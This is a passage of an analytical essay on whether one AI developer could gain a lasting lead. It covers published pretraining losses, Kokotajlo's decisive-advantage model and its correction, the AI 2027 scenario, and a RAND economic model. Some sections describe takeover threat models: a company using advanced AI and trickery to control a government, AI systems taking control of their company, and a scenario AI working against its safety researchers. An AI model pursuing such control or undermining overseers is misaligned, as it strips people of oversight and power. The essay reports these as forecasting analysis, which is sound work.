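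Ivanov's results make the explanation more plausible. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half the progress (35 to 75 per cent, allowing for uncertainty) therefore came from something other than a lower pretraining loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the proportion is the same for the leading closed models.

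A model with lower loss can be less capable, and models with the same loss can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it scored 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, while o3 scored 149. GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical losses, both higher than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. At Anthropic, scores rose by more than ten points across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet while loss stayed the same.

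### Anthropic's curve and its unreleased models

Anthropic published its losses on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI. The figures below are from 机器之心, which also gives scores on Anthropic's version of the index. A dash means 机器之心 doesn't give a score.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
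| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
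| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview. It fell about twice as fast between April and November 2026, including unreleased models. The speed-up is much smaller in the released models alone, so someone with access only to Anthropic's products would have missed most of it.

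Anthropic's loss of 0.225 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.732. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, explains that each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Repetitive code is easier to predict, and a company can also get a lower loss per token by dividing the text into smaller tokens. These differences affect all of one company's results in much the same way, so we can still see when its progress sped up.

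Even the slopes are only roughly comparable. Between March 2023 and November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell about twice as much as Anthropic's in absolute terms (0.178 against 0.088), but less as a proportion of its starting value (20 per cent against 28). The safest comparison is between each company's recent progress and its own past progress. METR has concluded that both companies' losses fell faster in 2026, and that the change was clearer for OpenAI, perhaps partly because its loss had been so flat before.

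The capability scores aren't enough to determine who leads either, even though they are on the same scale. Anthropic's November model scored 9.9 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, which probably favoured Claude. Anthropic also had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model, which may be the fairer comparison.

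### Leads that outsiders can't see

A company can make smooth progress internally and still appear to jump when it releases a model. Suppose its models gain one point a month on a benchmark and it releases one model a year. Its customers see no improvement for a year and then a gain of 12 points. A company could also make a sudden advance in private and release it in instalments, and its customers would see steady progress. Release dates alone therefore don't show whether a company's research progressed smoothly or suddenly.

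The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, for example, rose in two steps, by 6 points and then by 4.5. If the company's next public model is as good as the one it had in November, customers will see a single gain of 6.9 points over Fable 5.2.

At the time of METR's assessment, Anthropic's scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so 6.9 points equaled nearly three months of progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) had reported smaller gaps in METR's earlier data, where two internal versions were only 1.6 or 1.7 points above public models from the same dates, equivalent to about three weeks. However, dprkay thought the internal and public models were probably different versions of the same underlying models. The gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models may have grown, or METR's data may not have included the strongest models.

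Three months is short compared with GPT-4's year in the lead, but rivals learn less from an unreleased model than from a released one. They can't buy access to it, test it or train on its outputs, and they may not know it exists. Kaplan says the model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally, so its staff can benefit from it before anyone else.

Even outsiders given access by AI companies can't always report what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's commercial motive was reasonable, but readers could not check how METR had reached its conclusions.

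### What data would show who leads

The simplest improvement would be for every company to measure loss on the same text. Ivanov's work shows how they could do this. Its test used only text written after all the models' training data had been collected, and corrected for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. A trusted outside body could keep the text secret so that no company could train on it.

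A shared test would still be imperfect. Patel and Han avoided comparing their models by loss because they had trained them on different data, which can make a model better at predicting one kind of text without making it better overall. Testing on a broad mixture of texts would reduce this problem. Loss would also still not measure gains from reinforcement learning. And if companies agreed not to go below a certain loss, as Pachocki proposes, they would have a reason to make their losses look higher than they were. Kaplan thinks they could do this with almost no downside, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

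Dated capability tests of internal models would therefore be more useful for comparing companies. If evaluators gave every company's best internal model the same tests on the same day, with the same limits on time and computing, they could measure the lead in capability directly. With results from several dates, they could also calculate how long each follower took to reach the leader's earlier level. Records of when each model finished training, and how much computing it took, would help distinguish faster research from delayed releases and larger training runs.

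Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI does, how well people oversee their AI agents and how they allocate computing power. These figures would help explain why a company was speeding up, but a company could report excellent figures on all three and still be behind. The plan to give outside evaluators access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff may matter more. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has made a similar commitment. These evaluators could compare the two companies' unreleased models if both allowed it and let them publish the result.

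Publishing such data also informs competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's losses give them "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. Rivals now know that OpenAI has a model well beyond GPT-6.2 Astra. They also know the score of Anthropic's best internal model and that most of Anthropic's recent models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which might persuade a company with less computing power that it can still compete. Neither company explained how it achieved its results, so rivals would still have to work out the methods themselves.

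## Kokotajlo's model: a growing lead without a jump

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that a project that hoards its discoveries could get far ahead of the world even if AI never made a sudden jump. OpenAI and Anthropic hoarded the methods behind their 2026 training losses in this way. Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument. In the corrected version, a single leader is less likely, and it is clearer what a lead without a jump would depend on.

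### Thirty years of progress in a few months

Kokotajlo was answering people who expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth spread over many competing projects. Paul Christiano had said the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this for the sake of argument, but in the version of his essay that AI Impacts published, he still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

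Kokotajlo began with military history. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. He believes that a country 30 years ahead of its rivals would have had a decisive strategic advantage, but no country got that far ahead because several great powers advanced at about the same time.

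Thirty years of progress would take 3 years if progress became 10 times faster, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, if it became 100 times faster. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive in such a world. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. GPT-4 stayed in first place on Epoch AI's index for about a year, though the world was not changing nearly that fast at the time.

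### Public ideas and hoarded ideas

A common objection is that a project could overtake the world only if it innovated faster than everybody else combined. Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use all public ideas and its own secrets, but not other projects' secrets.

Suppose ten projects can all use 1,000 public ideas. The leader also has 100 private ideas and each of its nine rivals has 50, so the leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival can use 1,050. If every project finds one new idea a year for every ten it can use, and keeps its discoveries private, the leader finds 110 in the first year and each rival finds 105. The leader's advantage over each rival grows from 50 ideas to 55, even though the nine rivals together discover about 8.6 times as many ideas as the leader.

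The model only works if the leading project can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people would still be working in companies and governments much like today's. He cited the Soviet atomic bomb, which came four years after the American one despite Soviet spying. This is weak evidence about secrecy, since most of the delay came from obtaining uranium and building reactors. Kokotajlo also mentioned Britain's failure to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy would leak much more than an AI project, and Britain would have had to keep its secrets for decades.

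Readers of the essay disagreed about what a rival could do with stolen ideas when progress was so fast. One thought a few months might not be enough for the rival to learn to use the leader's code as well as the leader did. Another replied that the same AI tools would probably speed up that learning too.

Hoarding also costs money. Christiano objected that a project which refuses to sell its technology has less to spend on computing, so its competitors will outgrow it. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies often go years without a profit. DeepMind, for example, was losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year. But in a very fast-growing economy, even a rich parent could soon be unable to keep up. If the economy doubled every year, a fixed budget would shrink to an eighth of its original size relative to the economy after three years.

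A reader suggested that a company could avoid this problem by selling access to its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo liked the idea. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-4, although rivals caught up within about a year.

### Coalitions and supply chains

The followers might also form a coalition, sharing discoveries among themselves and withholding them from the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder to maintain than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking to each other in person. A large coalition would also leak, so the leader could learn the coalition's secrets more easily than the coalition could learn the leader's. And if a coalition succeeded, it would effectively be one big project, perhaps with a decisive advantage.

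Christiano didn't see why a coalition would need to be so unusual. Companies already charge others to use their inventions, and the ordinary world economy could work as the coalition. A project that stayed outside would have to buy what it needed without earning much. This disagreement depends largely on whether AI progress comes from a few people's insights or from computing, energy and data, which a project has to buy from others.

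Other readers thought Kokotajlo's historical comparison ignored supply chains. He had imagined the Germany of 1939 suddenly facing the world of 1910. One reader argued that Germany's tanks would run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel or steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have captured western Europe's industry first, or rebuilt its own economy within a year or two and then resumed the war. He later conceded that the reader might be right.

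Another reader recalled that whenever a new type of battleship appeared, every country with suitable shipyards switched to it and the arms race started again, so a better design gave its inventor little advantage over those countries. On this view, an AI project with brilliant secret methods could still lose its lead to a rival with more chips, and a rival without chips might gain little from learning the methods.

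### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo explained his mistake in 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had measured the lead in hoarded ideas when he argued that it would grow, but in years when he argued that it would be large enough. A lead can grow in ideas while staying the same or shrinking in years.

Suppose two projects each double their stock of ideas every year, and one is a year ahead. At first the leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100. Five years later the leader has 6,400 and the follower has 3,200. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 3,200, but the follower still needs one year to reach the leader's current level. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart, where the distance between them grows but the time between them stays the same.

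This alone would not defeat the argument. If the lead stays at one year while progress becomes ten times faster, that year contains ten times as much progress. The bigger problem is that projects don't keep all their ideas secret. Suppose a leader has 30 secret ideas and the public stock grows by 10 ideas a year. A follower that relies on public ideas needs three years to catch up. If the public stock starts growing by 100 ideas a year, the same 30 secrets give a lead of only 0.3 years.

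Faster progress also makes a shorter lead decisive, as Kokotajlo had argued. But in this example, the lead the project has and the lead it needs both become ten times shorter, so its 30 secrets leave it no closer to dominating the world than before. It benefits from the speed-up only if it also finds secrets faster. Kokotajlo calls smooth but rapid growth of this kind a "soft takeoff". He concluded that a project responsible for only a small part of the general progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

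Kokotajlo's own example was a leader that gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research and discovers the other 10 per cent itself. In the car comparison, most of the leading car's acceleration now comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. We can calculate the eventual lead by assuming that the stock of ideas doubles at regular intervals, secrets never leak and the follower has only public ideas. If the leader discovers a share *s* of its new ideas itself, it eventually has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many ideas as the follower. Its lead in time is then log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) doubling times, however far ahead it began.

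| Share of new ideas the leader discovers itself | Eventual lead if ideas double every year | Eventual lead if ideas double every month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 weeks | 5 days |
| 30% | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 1 year | 1 month |

The correction does less damage to Kokotajlo's argument if secrets take a fixed time to leak. Suppose the leader's 30 secrets are the discoveries it made in the past three years, and anything older has leaked. If all research becomes ten times faster but leaks still take three years, the leader will have 300 secrets instead of 30. At 100 public ideas a year, these again equal three years of public research. Kokotajlo had assumed something like this when he argued that spying would not speed up as much as research. After finding his mistake, he still thought this difference would make a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but he was unsure whether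 it would be enough.

A lead that stays the same length when measured in time can also become enormous in capability if growth keeps accelerating. If the leader's capability is 1/(10 − *t*) and the follower's is 1/(11 − *t*), where *t* is the time since the start, the follower is always one unit of time behind.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 1.2 |
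| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.91 | 11 |

Nearly all of the change in the ratio comes at the end. Until time 5, the gap between the two projects would have looked steady and unremarkable. The formula can't hold up to time 10, when the leader's capability would be infinite, but it shows how two projects on the same smooth path could briefly be very far apart.

### A country or a company

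Christiano's objection was mainly about size. Kokotajlo quotes him in the review as saying that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and later win a war easily. Such a power would need less time to do this as progress accelerated. But Christiano thought this unlikely for a company, which doesn't start with a large share of the world's resources as a major country does.

Another participant in the discussion roughly estimated that a project spending a billion dollars a year has about a hundred-thousandth of the world's income, so its share would have to double about 17 times to reach the whole. Most of the explanation would then have to cover how the project grew so large. Kokotajlo answered that income was a poor measure of the ability to take over, citing Hernán Cortés, who reached Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and soldiers and ruled it three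 years later.

In his review, Kokotajlo added that he was imagining a company that gained control of the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some trickery, all with the help of advanced AI, not a company at war with the United States. He usually also assumed that the company's AI systems had already taken control of the company. This answers Christiano's point about resources, but it replaces a general claim about leads with a more specific one about how well AI could manipulate a government.

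Kokotajlo also thought that a company making 30 per cent of the relevant research progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. In the simple model above, that share would eventually give it about 1.4 times as many ideas as a follower, which doesn't seem decisive by itself. The company would also need a way to increase its share, such as AI that speeds up its research more than its rivals'.

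### How *AI 2027* uses these ideas

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors and focuses on AI that can do AI research. AI 2027 measures how much this AI speeds up the company's research with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in ten months without AI.

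| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | State of the race |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Several rivals match OpenBrain's previous public model |
| January 2027 | 3 | China steals OpenBrain's newest model a month later |
| March 2027 | 4 | OpenBrain fully automates programming |
| June 2027 | 10 | OpenBrain keeps its best model private |
| August 2027 | 25 | China is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
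| September 2027 | 50 | China is still two months behind |

The multiplier covers only algorithms, which "AI 2027" estimates produce about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI can't speed up as easily, so in June OpenBrain's total progress is only about five times as fast as normal. Limited computing power also slows the algorithmic research. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any person and thinks 50 times as fast, but research is only 50 times as fast because the copies have to wait for experiments.

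OpenBrain hoards its discoveries much as Kokotajlo described in 2019. It keeps its two best models for its own research and in July 2027 sells only a weaker version of the newer one. But its methods leak more easily than its models. Its staff share homes with employees of other AI companies and could explain many of the methods in a short conversation. A spy keeps passing on research secrets until the US government starts tapping employees' phones.

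Chinese agents steal the model itself, using an insider's access to copy the weights from about 25 servers, roughly 4 per cent from each, in less than two hours. China had been about six months behind in mid-2026, and the theft brings it much closer but does little to speed up its progress afterwards. OpenBrain builds a better model the following month. By August China has the stolen model working but is still progressing only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has less computing power.

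In August, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and China's is 10. OpenBrain's was 10 in June, so this gap would appear even if China were following the same path with a constant two-month delay. But those two months now represent more progress. As OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25, it did between 20 and 50 months' worth of ordinary research on algorithms.

AI 2027 does project a longer delay, based on differences in computing power. China has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20 per cent, and new export controls make it harder for China to buy chips. If China took twice as long as OpenBrain to get from each level to the next, the delay would grow by about two weeks every month. The White House also considers taking other American companies' data centres and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50 per cent.

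The size of the lead affects how much care OpenBrain can take. When its safety researchers find signs that their newest AI is working against them, they want to stop using it. Their opponents answer that a pause could hand the lead to China. In the more hopeful of the story's two endings, the company slows down but has only a few months to make its AI safer. Lifland later said the authors had struggled to write a realistic ending with more time.

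### Why there was only one OpenBrain

Lifland explained the choice of a single leader in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). When the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and the obvious forecast was for one company to stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the number of leaders would have meant rewriting most of the story. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could have foreseen this by noticing that computing power would not be very concentrated. He attributes OpenAI's early lead mostly to its head start in using far more computing power than other companies.

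In *Compute Forecast*, one of the scenario's own background papers, Dean (2025) predicted that each of the two or three largest AI companies would use 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing by the end of 2027, up from 5 to 10 per cent. This would concentrate computing heavily but leave the leader with at least one rival of similar size. Dean expected China to keep a roughly constant 12 per cent and gradually combine it into one national project.

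Later estimates support the forecast that there would be several large American companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. Anthropic had less but was catching up, with about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity compared with OpenAI's 1.9, according to an internal OpenAI memo. Google DeepMind may have had as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, which is smaller than Dean expected, but it excludes smuggled chips, which Dean counted.

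Computing could still become much more concentrated. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing and quadruple their amount every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five. But this would produce two leaders, and neither could keep increasing its share for long without taking computing from the other.

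Lifland expects that in a close race, companies would release their best models sooner, giving outsiders a better idea of what AI could do. Several companies could also check each other's power, but they might trust each other less and race harder. Even a small lead might become decisive if the government favoured one company, since that company could probably crush competitors that were nearly as capable.

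### Whether automated research widens a lead

The newer model by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues helps separate the question of how fast AI speeds up its own development from whether the leader gets further ahead. The simplified version Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast focuses on *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Faster programming also helps, but an unlimited supply of programmers would make research only about 15 times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments.

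Let *E* be the efficiency of a project's software, meaning how much it can achieve with a given amount of computing. Let *S* be all the useful research it has done so far. Better software gives the project better research taste, and each tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies its research effort by 10^*M*. But further gains get harder to find, so each tenfold gain requires 10^*β* times as much accumulated research. With a fixed amount of computing, this gives

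d*S*/d*t* ∝ *E*^*M* and *S* ∝ *E*^*β*,

so that the growth rate of *E* is proportional to *E*^(*M* − *β*).

If *M* is greater than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and if *M* − *β* = 1, efficiency follows the same kind of curve as the 1/(10 − *t*) example. If *M* equals *β*, efficiency doubles at regular intervals, as in the example of 200 and 100 ideas. If *M* is smaller than *β*, each doubling takes longer than the last. Lifland's team estimates *M* partly from surveys about how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and *β* from AI's past progress. Both estimates are very uncertain.

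If two projects have the same *M*, *β* and computing power, and one is six months behind, it will reach every level six months after the leader, whatever the values of *M* and *β*. Automated research therefore doesn't by itself lengthen a lead in time. It can make the lead in capability grow enormously or shrink in proportion, depending on whether *M* or *β* is larger. The follower will fall further behind in time only if the projects differ in some other way, such as in their computing power or the secrets they hold.

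This model covers only feedback through software. If the feedback also runs through better chips, as in one of Forethought's cases, chip suppliers may help the company's rivals too. Having more computing power could also lengthen a company's lead, because a follower with less might gain very little from copying a design that mainly helps large training runs, like the one in Davidson's example.

The speed of the takeoff determines how much a given lead matters, and AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a wide range for that speed. It estimates how long people would need for each step without help from AI, then divides by the research multiplier. Going from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that far exceeds any would take people 19 years by its central estimate, with an 80 per cent range of 2.3 to 380 years. At a constant multiplier of 25, the step would take about nine months,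 with a range of five weeks to 15 years. In the fastest case, a developer with a two-month lead would finish the step before its nearest rival started, while in the slowest the lead would hardly matter.

The team has also become more cautious about the earlier stages. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. Lifland's central estimate was that superintelligence would follow two years after that point, with a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. Even so, Davidson read METR's autumn assessment as meaning that AI had roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, which is close to the twofold speedup OpenBrain reaches around the end of 2026.

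Critics doubt the later multipliers more than the early ones. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* objects to the end of the story, where research runs 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI. At that rate, a day would contain nearly seven years of ordinary progress. The article accepts that AI will speed up research, but asks for a list of the activities involved and what AI would need to accelerate each one. This matters for leads because any activity that can't be accelerated will delay the leader while its followers continue to advance.

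*AI 2027* also expects very fast research to run into limits. It gives the example of a field that would need 5 to 10 years of human research to get close to what is physically possible. With a multiplier of 100, AI would get there in 18 to 37 days. A follower two months behind would reach the same limit two months later, and the leader's advantage would disappear unless the leader had meanwhile found a new line of research or used its advantage to do something lasting.

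In 2026 Anthropic had the kind of lead that *AI 2027* treats as most important. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes Anthropic's programming agents as clearly the best for a time, and describes such agents as the main tool speeding up AI research. But OpenAI always stayed close, and by the time GPT-5.5 came out, many users thought the two companies were about level.

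This is some evidence against a lead that quickly compounds, but the effect would have been hard to see with such small multipliers. Suppose Anthropic's multiplier was 1.5 and OpenAI's was 1.25. In six months Anthropic would have done the equivalent of 9 months of ordinary research on algorithms and OpenAI 7.5, a difference of six weeks. With the multipliers of 25 and 10 that *AI 2027* gives for August 2027, the difference after six months would be seven and a half years.

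## RAND's model: when a lead between economies closes or widens

A lead in AI can also grow through the wider economy. A country with better AI can use it more widely, learn from using it, and spend the extra income on data centres. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), models these feedbacks between two competing economies. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. This differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it would not necessarily let the leader coerce anybody.

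### The equations

The model tracks the gap between the leader and the other economy in technology (*x*), deployment (*z*), hardware (*h*) and other capital (*k*). Technology is how productive each unit of work is, and deployment is how much work the economy has AI do. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the other economy's, so a gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Halving a gap turns a ninefold lead into a threefold one.

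The income gap is

*y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*),

where 0.3 is roughly capital's usual share of income. The leader starts with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which outside advantages widen its lead in technology, deployment and hardware. These advantages then fade, and the gaps change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = −*rx* + *β* · min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *sz* − *τ* · max(*z* − *h*, 0)

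d*h*/d*t* = *μy* − *qh*

In the first equation, *r* is the rate at which the technology gap closes as knowledge spreads to the follower. If better AI speeds up the leader's AI research enough to outweigh this spread of knowledge, *r* is negative and the gap widens by itself. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion. The *β* term represents learning from deployment and includes only the AI that the leader has the hardware to run.

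In the second equation, *ρ* is how strongly better technology increases deployment, and *s* is how fast the follower catches up in using AI. The last term slows deployment when it gets ahead of hardware. In the third equation, *μ* is how much of an income advantage goes into hardware, and *q* is how fast the hardware gap closes without that investment.

### The condition for a widening gap

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology gap is 1. The deployment gap then tends towards *ρ*/*s*, where better technology widens it as fast as the follower's catching up narrows it. Learning from that much extra deployment adds *βρ*/*s* a year to the technology gap, while diffusion removes *r*. The technology gap therefore closes only if *r* > *βρ*/*s*, or equivalently *rs* > *βρ*.

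If hardware is scarce, deploying more AI requires more hardware, which the leader buys with its higher income. The same reasoning gives *r*(*q* − *μ*) > *βμ*. Sytsma gets four cases by combining plentiful or scarce hardware with fast or slow investment.

| | Hardware doesn't limit deployment | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capital** | Gap closes if *rs* > *βρ* | Gap closes if *r*(*q* − *μ*) > *βμ* |
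| **Slow capital** | Same condition, but income responds later | Same condition, plus others on how capital and hardware grow together |

With fast capital, investors build up the leader's other capital as soon as its productivity rises. If the leader is 2.7 times as productive, its income is immediately 2.7 times as high. With slow capital, its income is only twice as high at first, then rises over several years. The delay gives the follower more time, but it can't turn a widening gap into a closing one when hardware is plentiful.

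Scarce hardware can close a gap that would otherwise widen. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, *r*, *s* and *q* are all 0.15, *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the gap would widen, because *rs* (0.0225) is less than *βρ* (0.08). With scarce hardware it closes, because *r*(*q* − *μ*) (0.015) is greater than *βμ* (0.01). But it would take about 30 years to halve, so the follower might find it hard to distinguish from permanent dominance.

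### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Closing of the technology gap (*r*) | −0.5 to 0.3 | How fast research knowledge loses value; estimates of automated AI research |
| Closing of the deployment gap (*s*) | 0.09 to 0.36 | The spread of smartphones |
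| Closing of the hardware gap (*q*) | 0.10 to 0.37 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from deployment (*β*) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of technology on deployment (*ρ*) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Reinvestment in hardware (*μ*) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Investment of 0.3 to 10 per cent of national income |

RAND bases its model's rate of technology diffusion on a common assumption that research knowledge loses about 15 per cent of its value a year. At that rate the technology gap halves in a little under five years, and at the fastest rate in the model's range it halves in 2.3 years.

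The gap between the two economies closed in 844 runs of RAND's model and widened in the other 3,156. In 2,024 of those 3,156, the leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining 1,132, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher after 20 years, so describing all 3,156 as cases of one economy dominating the other would be misleading.

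| Head start | Gap closes (fast / slow capital) | Hundredfold gap within 20 years (fast / slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly affected whether it closed, because the conditions above don't depend on the size of the initial lead. A sudden jump at the beginning would have the same effect as a longer head start. Sytsma did not simulate later jumps and acknowledges that breakthroughs might not fit the model's smooth equations.

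Of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, 1,942 came from runs with an intelligence explosion. Those gaps took about ten years on average to open, and the others generally took longer. The loop from income to hardware to learning caused 80 of the others, and the loop between technology and deployment caused two. Dominance without an intelligence explosion is therefore possible in this model but uncommon. Roughly 2,500 runs must have included an explosion, since five-eighths of the range for *r* is negative. Nearly four-fifths of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the rest.

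The loop between technology and deployment is rare, even though its condition is easy to meet. With *r* at 0.15 and *s* in the middle of its range, about 85 per cent of possible combinations of *β* and *ρ* would make the gap widen. But as the leader deploys more AI, it usually runs short of hardware, and the slower hardware loop takes over.

That loop needs heavy investment. If *r* is 0.15 and *q* is 0.25, the gap can't widen through hardware at the lowest value of *μ*, which Sytsma based on 2025 cloud spending. For it to widen, *μ* would have to be about ten times higher, equivalent to investing roughly 3 per cent of national income, even with the strongest learning from deployment in the range.

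### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, *denial*, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. The other, *containment*, limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred within the 20 years.

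| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial delayed the hundredfold gaps it didn't prevent. Medium denial delayed them by about eleven months if there was an intelligence explosion and nearly five years if there wasn't. In explosion runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower began early, roughly twice as many as when the follower waited for a fivefold gap.

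Sytsma concludes that the timing of a follower's action may matter more than its force. This conclusion is less convincing for runs without an explosion. In those runs, strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial from the same starting point, and an early delay made little difference to how often strong denial worked.

The poor results against an explosion also depend on the size of the policies' effects. Medium denial raises *r* by only 0.04, which can't make it positive if it started at −0.3. A follower that copied the leader's methods much faster might do better. A follower may also be unable to impose denial at all. In the best-known case of AI chip controls, the leader imposed them on the follower, when the United States restricted sales to China.

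### Does an intelligence explosion have to favour the leader?

In this model, an intelligence explosion is enough for lasting dominance almost by definition, because a negative *r* means that the technology gap grows by itself even after diffusion. To set the limit of −0.5, Sytsma assumed that automated research would make the leader's software progress four times as fast, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after rivals had copied the rest. If rivals copied nearly all of the speed-up, AI research could accelerate enormously without making *r* negative.

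In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026), like Lifland's team, compares the boost that better AI gives to research with how quickly research gets harder. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, improvements amplify each other. When developers learn from one another, the ratio can be above 1 for the whole field even when it is below 1 for each developer alone.

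Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of improvement leads to 0.7 further units at the company that made it and 0.4 at its only rival. The total grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so the field accelerates. But if one company starts a unit ahead, that extra unit produces a difference of only 0.3 units in the next round, and the gap soon disappears. Acceleration widens the lead only if the leader keeps enough of the gains from its own improvements.

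### How fast does AI diffuse?

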